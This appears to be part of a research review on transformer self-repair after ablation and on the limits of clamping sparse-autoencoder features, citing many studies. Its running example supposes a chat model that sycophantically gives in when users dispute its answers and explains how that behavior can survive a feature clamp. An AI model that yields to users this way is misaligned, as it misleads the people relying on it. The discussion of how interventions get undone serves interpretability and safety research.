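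Heads also oppose answers in tasks that don't involve names or repeated words. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examines heads that help a model apply a rule after seeing examples of it in the prompt, and divides them into writers, which support the answer, and cancellers, which suppress it. The researchers assign these roles by changing the rule that the examples demonstrate, then keep them fixed while ablating heads separately and jointly on 500 new prompts. They assign roles before ablation because a head that looks like a canceller in the damaged model may not be one in the intact model.

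### How much of a prediction is opposition?

Oskin measured how common opposition is across whole models. He divided each model into single neurons and single entries of an attention head's output. For each prediction, he added up everything that raised the logit of the predicted token and, separately, everything that lowered it. He did this in 18 models, which included six small ones he had trained himself and twelve public ones with 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

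In the median model, the opposing contributions were seven times as large as the net result. For example, if the components together give the predicted token 10 logits, they add about 80 and subtract about 70. In the model that Oskin studied most closely, which has the same basic design as GPT-2 Small, the opposing contributions were twenty times as large as the net result.

Oskin's other results suggest that these totals don't represent a large counterforce that an ablation would release. The opposition is spread very thinly across components. He needed about half of his main model's 46,080 components to reach 90% of all contributions, counting positive and negative ones alike, while the 53 largest positive contributions were enough to match 90% of the net result. He interprets most of the opposition as a side effect of how the model carries and organizes information in the stream.

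Oskin also looked for groups of components that suppress a particular token. In each model, he took a hundred pairs of passages that ended in the same four tokens but led to different confident predictions. The losing token's net support was positive in at least 95% of pairs, and it lost because the winning token had three to five logits more. Removing eight of the winner's strongest supporters changed the prediction in 30 to 72% of pairs. Removing eight of the loser's strongest opponents made the loser win in only 8 to 26%, and Oskin reports that these removals would have helped any other token equally.

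A model could have a head that does copy suppression, which lowers one specific word, even if nothing specifically suppresses most losing tokens. Copy suppression requires a word that is both predicted and already in the text, but Oskin chose his pairs by their last four tokens and by how confident the model was.

The amount of opposition also doesn't determine how much self-repair follows an ablation, because opposing contributions that stay the same produce none. Oskin tested the response separately in his main model by removing the 4, 16 or 64 components that contributed most to a prediction. The predicted token's logit fell by only 42%, 50% and 47% of the amount their contributions implied. He attributes the shortfall to self-repair, but because he measured raw logits, it also includes whatever the final normalization restored.

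### Correction by the next layer

Erasing neurons and copy suppression can both be detected by their effect on the logit of a particular token. But in the middle of a model, where the developer's feature is, most of what a layer writes has little direct effect on any logit. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, therefore compared the vectors that layers add to the residual stream. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

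If each layer only added to what earlier layers had written, the similarities between layers' outputs should be around zero or positive. On about 100,000 tokens of text, the researchers found this for most pairs of layers. But in five of seven families of open models (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), a layer's output tended to oppose the previous layer's, with an average similarity of about −0.2. This pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers.

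If both layers write vectors of the same length, an average similarity of −0.2 means that the later layer cancels a fifth of the earlier layer's output along that output's direction. This is far from what chance would produce. The stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, and two random vectors of that size usually have a similarity within 0.02 of zero. Layer outputs aren't random, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared one layer's output on one token with the next layer's output on a different token. These similarities averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

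The correction was absent in GPT-2 and in Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the design of these models may be responsible, since both include dropout after the attention and MLP parts of each layer. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the backup behavior in GPT-2, but here dropout accompanies the absence of a form of compensation. This correlation is weak evidence because it rests on only two model families. However, since GPT-2 lacks correction between neighboring layers, such correction can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

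Models learn this correction during pretraining, the initial phase in which they learn to predict text. OLMo 7B, whose developers published intermediate versions, showed no consistent pattern of correction 5% of the way through training. By 21%, the correction had appeared in the middle layers, and it then grew stronger and spread to more layers. It developed the same way in two OLMo 2 models.

Normalization might explain part of the correction. Most models normalize the residual stream before each attention or MLP component reads it, so these components receive no information about its magnitude. A layer might therefore add too much, and the next layer might remove some of it. Patrawala and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because the correction persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalize at different points.

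How often corrections occur depends on the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, they were more common for numbers, dates and punctuation than for ordinary words such as "sustainability". They also increased with a token's position, by about one correction for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. A developer who tests only short conversations may therefore see less correction than occurs in users' longer ones.

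### What happens when a layer's contribution is scaled

Two neighboring layers could oppose each other because both respond to something earlier. To test whether the later layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of the earlier layer's contribution in the input to the later one:

input to next layer = stream before the earlier layer + (1 + α) × earlier layer's contribution

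They varied α from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At −1 the contribution is missing, at 0 it has its normal strength, and at 1 it is doubled. For each value they measured the similarity between the original contribution and what the next layer wrote.

The next layer's opposition increased almost linearly with the strength of the earlier layer's contribution. This is direct evidence that the next layer's output depends on the earlier layer's.

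When the contribution was removed entirely (α = −1), the similarity became positive in some layers, most clearly in the earlier ones. The next layer was then writing part of the missing contribution itself. Anti-erasure alone would not produce this result, because ending the cancellation would stop the next layer's output from opposing the missing vector without making it resemble that vector. The information needed to write that content must have been available elsewhere in the stream.

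Patrawala and colleagues caution that the response may be an artifact of the intervention, because a model with a layer's contribution missing is in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. They add that the boost might come from another self-repair mechanism, unrelated to the correction they describe.

They next asked whether the correction weakens everything the earlier layer writes or only certain parts of it. For a small change to its input, a layer's response is approximately linear, which means that a fixed matrix (the Jacobian) converts the change in input into a change in output. Patrawala and colleagues used a symmetrized version of this matrix to find directions in which the response is simply a multiple of the change. That multiple is the eigenvalue λ. Since the layer adds its response to the stream, a change of size 1 in such a direction leaves the layer with size 1 + λ:

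| Eigenvalue λ | What remains after the next layer | What happens to the change |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | The layer cancels it completely |
| 0 | 1 | The layer leaves it alone |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | The layer amplifies it by half |

They examined the 50 directions in which the earlier layer had written most, in 50 cases with correction and 50 without. The eigenvalues clustered around 0 in the cases without correction, but had one peak near −1 and another near 0.5 in the cases with it. The next layer therefore removes some parts of its input almost completely and strengthens others, rather than weakening everything uniformly.

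The effect of an ablation can therefore depend heavily on its direction. Removing a small amount of something the next layer would have cancelled changes almost nothing later in the model, while removing the same amount of something it would have amplified causes a change one and a half times as large as the amount removed. These figures hold only for small changes, because they rely on a linear approximation. Its error is about 5% when a layer's contribution changes by less than a tenth, and removing a contribution completely is far outside that range.

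Patrawala and colleagues interpret the two peaks as a "propose-and-reject" process, in which one layer writes several candidate interpretations and the next uses the context to remove the wrong ones. For the "202" at the end of "1,808,202", one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove all but "million". They say they have not explicitly tested this reading. The experiments show that the next layer cancels some directions, but nobody has shown that those directions represent rejected interpretations.

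### Consequences for steering

The correction may explain why developers often have to increase features so much to steer a model. Templeton and colleagues sometimes had to set a feature to as much as ten times its highest normal value to steer Claude 3 Sonnet. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that smaller increases may fail because the next layer cancels them. When they amplified a layer's contribution to more than about twice its normal strength, the correction began to level off and then weaken, so a very large increase might work where a moderate one does not.

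This is an inference from two separate sets of results. Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's entire output and did not steer a model with individual features. They also did not examine Claude 3 Sonnet, so it isn't known whether that model's layers correct each other.

If their reading is right, it also affects which features are worth ablating. An SAE trained on one layer can't distinguish content that will persist from content that the next layer will remove. In many conversations, the feature that is active when a user disputes an answer might represent content that the next layer would remove even if the feature weren't clamped at zero. Patrawala and colleagues propose using the Jacobian to find directions that the next layer leaves unchanged and intervening on those, but they have not yet tried it.

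## Does the model react to the damage, or does ablation release an opposition that was already there?

When a later part of a model contributes more after an ablation, it may be a reserve that does little while the earlier component works and becomes active when that component's signal is lost. Alternatively, it may have been responding to the signal all along, usually by counteracting it, and have less to counteract once the signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues argue for the second view and call such a component a counterweight.

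The answer affects how much a developer can learn about self-repair before ablating anything. If the opposition was already there, the components responsible are active in the intact model, so a developer could in principle find them and estimate their response in advance. Components that only react to the damage might show no sign of their role until the ablation.

An ordinary ablation can't distinguish between the two views, because it compares only two states of the model, and either view can explain a change between them. Ahmad and colleagues therefore weakened a signal in steps. A reserve should respond only once the signal falls below some threshold, whereas a counterweight's contribution should change in proportion to the signal throughout.

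### Weakening a signal by degrees

The experiment used the true/false task on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The researchers paired each true statement with a false one, made by replacing the last part with another of the same kind, such as a different sport. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. The score was the average logit of words for the correct verdict minus the average logit of words for the wrong one.

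The signal came from the one or two neurons behind much of each model's verdict, which the researchers call the core. They set each core neuron to a chosen dose, λ, of its normal signal:

activation = midpoint + λ × (normal activation − midpoint)

The midpoint is halfway between the neuron's activations on the statement and on its partner. A dose of 1 therefore leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its signal and −1 reverses it. The researchers also tested doses of −3, −5 and −7, which push the neuron far past full reversal.

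At each dose, they measured a later unit's contribution to the verdict, E. They replaced the unit's activation with the one it has on the partner statement at the same dose, and recorded how far the score fell. E is positive if the unit supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it. Unlike a direct effect, E includes the unit's effects through still later parts of the model.

Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, the contributions roughly followed a line:

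E = own + γ × λ

The slope γ is how strongly the unit depends on the core's signal. The term "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay, because it passes the signal on.

One neuron in Mistral's last layer has values of about −0.4 for both terms, so in the intact model it takes about 0.8 logits off the correct verdict. Removing the core's signal reduces this to about 0.4, because the other half of the neuron's opposition comes from elsewhere. Reversing the signal reduces it to about zero. The opposition falls by about the same amount at each step, whereas a reserve with a threshold would have stayed at its first value for some of the steps and then changed quickly.

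The researchers chose the later units from the models' weights, before running any doses. They took single neurons, and single directions in the outputs of heads and MLP layers, that strongly raise or lower the logits of words related to truth or falsity. Of these units, 81 came late enough in the model to respond to the core. Sixty-eight of them had a slope reliably different from zero, and these were 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff.

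The researchers fitted these lines to measurements at three doses, 1, 0 and −1, and then ran each model at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model. The typical error was 9% of a unit's range.

They repeated the experiment on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, where other researchers had already chosen the components. This time the core was the two name movers in the tenth layer, and each pair consisted of a sentence and the same sentence with the names exchanged. Of the ten heads in the known circuit that come after the core, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy suppression head had the steepest slope, at −0.89, about seven times the next largest.

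Two of the other three heads barely responded. The response of the third, the other negative name mover, followed a curve. When the researchers also controlled the copy suppression head, the curve became a line, so this third head had been responding to the name movers largely through the copy suppression head.

### How large a dose is an ordinary ablation?

With zero, mean or resample ablation, the dose depends on the prompt. Rearranging the formula gives it for any replacement value:

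λ = (replacement − midpoint) / (normal activation − midpoint)

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2:

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Mean over both kinds of statement | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled from a similar true statement | 3 | 1 | −1 |
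| Resampled from a similar false statement | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Zero ablation more than reverses the signal on the true statement but doubles it on the false one, so a researcher who averages over both statements would be mixing opposite effects. Resampling either changes nothing or reverses the signal, depending on which text supplies the replacement.

Mean ablation works well for this pair but not for every pair. If the neuron's activations on another pair are 2.6 and 2.4, replacing them with the same mean of 2 gives a dose of −5 on the first statement, because even a modest change is large compared with the small difference between the two activations. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as extreme as 5.1 under mean ablation. In GPT-2 Small, mean ablation of the two name mover heads gave a typical dose of about zero, but it fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 8% of pairs for one head and 40%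 for the other.

Rushing and Nanda saw self-repair vary from token to token, and some of that variation could come from differences in how much signal the ablation removed. A later unit with a fixed slope would respond more strongly on tokens where the ablation removed more.

The same arithmetic applies to the clamped feature in the chat model that gives in to users. If its strength is 4 when a user disputes an answer and 0 otherwise, clamping it at zero is a dose of −1 whenever a user objects. Clamping it at −4 is a dose of −3, which is outside the range in which the law held for neurons. Ahmad and colleagues did not test SAE features, so we don't know whether later components also respond linearly to those.

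If the law holds, it limits how counterweights can undo a fix. Clamping a part of the model at a constant value means that later components get the same input from that part on every prompt. Counterweights may then oppose the behavior less in general, but the clamped part can't give them any information about whether a user has objected. If the model still gives in only when users object, that information must be reaching the output by another route.

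### Weighing the case for counterweights

The straight line is an approximation. The two new doses lay between doses the researchers had already used, so a good prediction there shows that the response is smooth but not that it is straight. Interpolating between neighboring measurements predicted the new ones better than the fitted lines did, with about a quarter of the squared error, and a gentle curve did better still. Beyond a dose of −1, most units responded less than their lines predicted.

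Each measurement is also an average over hundreds of statement pairs, so a unit's average contribution could change gradually even if the unit had a sharp threshold at a different dose for each pair. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a single threshold shared by all statements than against thresholds in general. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled a whole layer's output, the next layer's opposition also grew almost linearly, which gives some independent support for a gradual response.

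The word "counterweight" can mislead, because Ahmad and colleagues define it by the slope alone, so a unit can qualify without opposing the correct answer. One counterweight, a direction in a Mistral attention head, adds about 0.22 logits to the correct verdict in the intact model, 0.30 when the core's signal is removed and 0.39 when it is reversed. In GPT-2 Small, one of the seven counterweights is the third name mover, which supports the correct name in the intact model.

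The researchers describe a unit with a negative slope as combining support from other sources with some opposition to the core. One could equally describe it as a backup that contributes more as the core contributes less, because both descriptions give the same equation. The experiment is good evidence that the response is gradual and that much of it was present before the ablation, but it doesn't show that ablation releases an opposition in every such unit.

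The researchers also looked for the slopes in the models' weights. They measured how closely the direction the core writes in matches the direction each later unit reads, and ranked the units by this match. This ranking agreed fairly well with the ranking by size of slope, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.82, so the slopes are unlikely to be a product of the intervention. The agreement doesn't favor counterweights over reserves, because a reserve would also need weights that read the core's signal. The match also doesn't show whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay.

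The main results all come from one task, with the answer read at a single token, and from units chosen for their recognizable vocabulary. The researchers note that the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to this selection. The GPT-2 test avoids the selection problem but is small. When the measurements from the intact model were left out, two of the later heads no longer had reliable slopes, and one earlier head, which the intervention can't affect, gained one.

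Ahmad and colleagues also accept that their results don't rule out a component that is unconnected to the core in the intact model and starts working only after an ablation. Their method could miss such a component because they didn't search the whole model for changes.

### Two estimates for normalization

According to Ahmad and colleagues, the final normalization explains at most 4.5% of the response they examined. Rushing and Nanda had put its contribution at around 30%. The two figures look contradictory, but they differ in almost every respect:

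| | Rushing and Nanda | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of what | The ablated head's direct effect | The change in one later neuron's contribution |
| Score | The logit of one token | The difference between two sets of logits |
| Intervention | Resample ablation of a head | Moving neurons toward, and past, their opposite values |
| Sample | Many heads in several models | One neuron in each of three models |

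The choice of score matters because rescaling all logits changes a single large logit much more than a difference between two similar ones. The intervention matters because normalization produces repair when an ablation shortens the residual stream. Setting a neuron to the value it has on the opposite statement replaces one active signal with another, which doesn't necessarily shorten the stream. At a dose of −1, the normalization divisor changed by about 2% or less in most cases and by 8% in one. Ahmad and colleagues say that their figure doesn't carry over to ablations that delete a component's output.

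*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* provides a useful third estimate because it combines zero ablation with a difference between two logits. In six Pythia models, normalization made up for 1% to 15% of the removed contribution. These figures are more relevant than the other two estimates for a developer who wants to know whether one answer will still score higher than another.

### Released suppression and backup

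*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also tests how much of the repair comes from released opposition. The researchers disabled heads that retrieve the correct name and split the resulting repair into three parts:

repair = released suppression + backup + normalization

Released suppression is how much less the copy suppression heads lower the correct name's logit after ablation. Backup is the net change in the direct contributions of all other remaining heads and MLP layers.

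In the intact GPT-2 XL, the copy suppression heads reduced the correct name's lead by 0.41 logits. When the researchers disabled ten retrieval heads, this suppression fell by 0.32 logits. Total repair was 0.97 logits. The drop in suppression and the 0.51 logits from backup account for most of it, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. When they disabled twenty or more heads, backup contributed at least twice as much as released suppression.

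Copy suppression can't add much more repair than this. Once the heads' 0.41 logits of opposition are gone, they could restore more only by starting to support the name. Any increase in repair after further damage therefore has to come from other parts of the model.

This is evidence against explaining self-repair by copy suppression alone, but weaker evidence against explaining it by counterweights in general. The study counts everything left over as "backup", including neurons that had opposed the correct name and now oppose it less, and heads of the kind that Ahmad and colleagues classify as counterweights. In GPT-2 Small, five of their seven counterweights are heads that Wang and colleagues had named backups. The two studies may therefore be using different names for the same response.

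*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also examines how backup heads respond by leaving the retrieval heads in the Pythia models working but hiding their output from selected later heads. If those later heads responded to the absence of the retrieved name in their own input, hiding the output should have been enough to activate them.

The copy suppression heads responded by lowering the correct name's logit less. The backup heads contributed the same as before or slightly less, although they had contributed more when the retrieval heads were fully disabled. The backup heads therefore seem to respond to changes that other components make after an ablation. This doesn't fit a backup head that directly detects a missing signal, or a counterweight that directly reads the signal. It is still compatible with the dose law, which measures a unit's total dependence on the core, including dependence through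 other components.

So a developer who searches for heads that read directly from the ablated head could miss the ones that compensate for it.

### Why larger models recover less

The same split helps to explain why the larger Pythia models recovered a smaller share of what they lost on this task. The figures below are in logits, and the three kinds of repair add up to the total in each model:

| Model | Contribution removed | Released suppression | Backup | Normalization |
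|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Released suppression accounted for most of the recovery in the smallest model but none in the next two, where backup restored roughly the whole loss or more. Both effects were small in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more. A developer therefore can't tell from model size alone which mechanism to expect.

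The largest model has less suppression to release. In the intact models, copy suppression heads lower the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits (25% of the lead) in Pythia-410M and 0.2 logits (5%) in Pythia-12B. The comparison uses two copy suppression heads in every model, so if larger models spread suppression across more heads, some of it would be counted as backup.

The researchers suggest that smaller models need more suppression because their middle layers favor the correct name too strongly. To check this, they converted the residual stream after each layer into logits, as if the model ended there. In the four smaller models, the correct name's lead over the other name peaked before the end and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the end.

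They also examined saved copies of four models from different stages of training. The excess in the middle layers and the amount of suppression broadly rose and fell together. This fits the explanation but can't establish it, because they didn't change either one to see whether the other followed. The excess also depends on what the correct name is compared with. When they compared it with the average of all other tokens instead of the other name, its lead peaked at the last layer in all six models.

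When the researchers held both the copy suppression heads and the selected backup heads at their outputs from the intact run, the loss in the three largest models was larger than the contribution they had removed. In Pythia-2.8B, removing 0.89 logits led to a loss of 1.77. Either the ablation or holding so many heads fixed must have also made other components do worse, and the heads' normal responses had been masking this.

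The evidence on model size comes from one task, although released suppression also declined with size in a second family, the OPT models.

### Why would training produce self-repair?

Dropout would train a model to compensate for lost components, but the Chinchilla model compensates even though it was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggested instead that training itself might occasionally break components, acting as a "natural dropout".

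McGrath and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it. They mentioned superposition as an alternative. If components share overlapping directions, some may respond to one another's signals without any benefit.

If most self-repair is released opposition, training may not have had to reward robustness to produce it. Copy suppression, for instance, improves predictions on ordinary text, and its response to ablation could be a side effect. Rushing and Nanda came to suspect something similar from their work on normalization. They first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, then found that part of it followed arithmetically from a change in the normalization divisor.

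The question is then why the opposition exists. For the opposition in the true/false experiment, there is no explanation comparable to copy suppression. The strongest counterweight in Qwen2.5 takes almost 2.9 logits off the correct verdict for both true and false statements, and the researchers don't identify a task for which this is useful.

They did find that the opposition comes from pretraining. The same units responded in versions of the four models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. In Qwen2.5, these units restored 22–27% of the damage before instruction training and 9–10% after it. The percentage fell even though the units restored a larger amount, because the verdict had grown much more.

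Rushing and Nanda discuss another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream contains a draft of the answer and each layer reduces the remaining error. For example, heads in several layers may be able to copy a name. Normally the earliest one copies it and writes a signal that the task is complete, so the later heads have no effect. If the earliest head is ablated, the task remains incomplete and a later head copies the name.

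To look for such a signal, the researchers added a head's output back into the residual stream that head reads. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, in proportion to the amount added, as one would expect if its output indicates that its task is done. But other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture of the two responses.

Other evidence also limits the hypothesis. In the indirect-object circuit, some heads depend on information from specific earlier heads, so a later head couldn't easily take over every step. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks are too complex for several heads to perform in turn, and that others, such as the work of previous-token heads, are too basic.

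Iterative inference would also produce a gradual response. If a later head supplies whatever part of the answer is still missing, its contribution grows steadily as the earlier signal shrinks, giving the same negative slope as a counterweight. The dose experiment therefore counts against reserves that switch on suddenly but is compatible with iterative inference. The Pythia experiment in which backup heads failed to respond is a greater problem for iterative inference. If the retrieval heads' output signaled that the task was complete, hiding it from the backup heads should have activated them.

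Some robustness to damaged prompts can arise without any training on damage. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained two small transformers, with 4 and 10 layers of attention heads and no MLP layers, only on intact number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, which the models learned to continue. When they corrupted between 10% and 90% of the positions in new sequences, for example by replacing numbers with wrong ones, the models could often still predict the correct next number.

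Researchers traced the recovery by replacing the model's activations at chosen positions with those from an intact sequence. In the first layer of the larger model, the replacement had about 20 times as much effect at corrupted positions as at intact ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, the intact positions mattered more, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. Disabling half or all of the heads in any single layer left accuracy nearly unchanged on average.

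Garg and Beck call this related to self-repair but distinct from it, because the damage is in the input. The sequences are also highly redundant, since a few intact numbers are often enough to work out the rule. A model that learns to combine evidence from many positions will tolerate errors in some of them, even if training never rewarded that tolerance. Something similar might happen inside language models when several components carry overlapping information. But that would better explain why a behavior survives an ablation than why particular heads change their output afterwards.

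## Why can a behavior survive when its sparse autoencoder feature is clamped?

The developer of the chat model also clamped to zero the SAE feature that is active when a user disputes an answer. The residual stream may still contain other information that the user has objected, because one SAE feature doesn't necessarily capture everything about a concept.

The behavior can survive because the residual stream already contained other information about the objection, which is redundancy, or because a later layer adds more information about the objection than it does in the intact model, which is self-repair.

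Redundancy alone can keep a behavior going after a clamp, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model represents "the user disagrees" as one direction in the stream, with a strength of 10 in some conversation. The developer's feature supplies 6 of this, two related features supply 1.5 each, and the last 1 is in the remainder. A later component makes the model give in whenever the strength is above 3. Clamping the feature at zero leaves 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4, so the component still fires. The clamp has removed 60% of the signal, but the behavior continues without any later component compensating. If the component's output instead equaled the amount by which the strength exceeds 3, the clamp would reduce that output from 7 to 1.

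### Splitting and absorption

The two related features in the example could come from feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a concept among several narrower features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to identify the first letter from Gemma 2 2B's activations, then looked for SAE features with directions similar to those of the probes. In one SAE, they found two features for the letter L, one active on words starting with a lowercase "l" and the other on words starting with a capital "L". Clamping only the lowercase feature would leave the capital feature unchanged.

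These splits are fairly easy to find. Chanin and colleagues trained further probes that could use only a few SAE features, and counted a split whenever adding one more feature clearly improved the probe. Both features for L also have obvious meanings, so a developer who knew about one would probably recognize the other.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. An SAE for an early layer had a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model could name the first letter of "short" and the probe could detect it. Another feature, which was active on variants of "short", carried the information instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the general feature's, but it was about five times as strong on this word, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction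 as the general feature normally would.

The model used this information. On "short", ablating the specific feature affected the answer far more than ablating any other feature. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the feature, ablating what was left no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption happens because SAE training penalizes active features. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can store the letter inside the "short" feature and leave the general "starts with S" feature off. It then reconstructs the activation equally well with one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy SAE with four concepts. The SAE learned one clean feature for each concept when the concepts occurred independently. But when one concept occurred only together with a more general one, the general feature turned off whenever the specific one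 was active.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and some they trained for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active features. Their measure probably misses cases, because it counts absorption only when the general features are completely inactive and a single other feature clearly dominates. It also relies on ablation, which doesn't work in the last third of the model. SAEBench, a later set of tests for SAEs, uses a revised measure. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that this version calculates how much each feature contributes to the probe, so it works at all layers. However, it no longer checks whether the model uses the information.

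In the chat model, the SAE might have a separate feature for users who write "Are you sure?" and another for disputes about arithmetic. If these have absorbed the general feature, the general feature is already at zero in such conversations, so clamping it at zero changes nothing. The behavior therefore survives there without the model having to repair anything.

### Clamping below zero

If clamping at zero isn't enough, a developer can try a negative value. In the invented example, holding the feature at −2 lowers the total strength from 4 to 2, and the component stops firing. The table adds two more invented conversations. In one, a specific feature has absorbed the general one and supplies 9 of the 10 units, and the remainder supplies the other 1. In the other, the user hasn't objected.

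| Feature held at | Objection, general feature active | Objection, general feature absorbed | No objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not clamped | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| −2 | 2 | 8 | −2 |
| −8 | −4 | 2 | −8 |

The component fires above 3, so the developer has to clamp the feature to about −8 to stop it in all three conversations. In conversations where nobody has objected, that clamp pushes the stream's value along the feature's direction to −8. Later components may respond to this large negative value as a signal, for example of strong agreement from the user. The feature's direction will usually also overlap with those of other concepts, so every extra unit the developer subtracts changes how the model represents those concepts too.

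Applying the negative clamp only where the feature is already active would leave conversations without an objection unchanged, but it would also skip every conversation in which another feature has absorbed the general one.

### The remainder

Researchers who ablate features usually keep the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct, so any information about the concept in that part survives the clamp. As with a split feature, this is redundancy because the information was there before the ablation. However, no feature in the SAE's dictionary represents it.

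Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the remainder, the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct, using public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map to predict the remainder from the full activation, then tested it on new activations. The map explained 15% to 72% of the remainder's variance, depending on the SAE. They take this to mean that SAEs fail to learn large groups of directions.

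They then trained new SAEs on the predictable and unpredictable parts of one SAE's remainder. The SAE for the unpredictable part reconstructed its input less well and learned features that were harder to interpret. This suggests that the features the original SAE had missed were mainly in the predictable part. Leaving out either part made the language model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to the part's size.

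A larger SAE can learn some of the missing features, but probably not everything. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part hardly shrank as the SAEs grew. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

Later theoretical work suggests why a concept might stay in the remainder. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions under which including a missing concept would increase the training penalty on active features by more than it would reduce the reconstruction error. Under those conditions, the SAE can leave the concept out permanently. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a feature can also be weaker than the concept it stands for, or vanish altogether. In the invented example, the model's own signal might be 7 while the SAE feature's value is 6, and the missing unit would be in the remainder.

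The SAE's training data also matters. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on clinical text with Google's general-purpose SAEs for the same model, Gemma 2 9B. The general-purpose SAEs left more linearly predictable structure in their reconstruction error. A company that uses a general SAE to find one narrow behavior may therefore miss directions that an SAE trained on suitable conversations would learn.

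*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that suppressed behavior could be recovered while the features stayed clamped, and traces the recovery mainly to the SAE's remainder. A developer could also discard the remainder, but that would remove everything else in it, on every token the model processes.

### Another SAE would have divided the concept differently

Splitting and absorption depend on the SAE as well as on the language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE to its closest partner in another, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both matches gave the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

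By this standard, two SAEs for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Two larger SAEs for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30%. Across nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had a clear meaning, so a second training run may not find a feature again even if it is interpretable.

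The second SAE may still capture the information despite the missing features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs, though this test compared only the directions that features write. Most features almost always reappeared, while a smaller group almost never did.

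Individual features in the second group were rarely reproducible, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different training runs often divide the same region into different features. If a concept occupies such a region, clamping a single feature removes only part of it, and which part depends on the seed.

The raw percentages may overstate this problem for the developer's feature. The unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. They were active less often than the stable ones, but even removing four times as many of them to compensate did much less harm to the model's predictions. A feature for users who disagree is more like the stable ones, which more often represented phrases and broader meanings, but only a comparison with other SAEs could show that it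 is stable.

Two features can point in nearly the same direction and still do different things. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ablated a feature in one SAE and, separately, its match in an SAE with another seed, then compared the changes in the network's output. He counted the two ablations as equivalent if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pair passed when he shuffled the matches. Features that point the same way may be active in different places, which can make a pair fail. The networks processed images, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

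### Is any single feature necessary?

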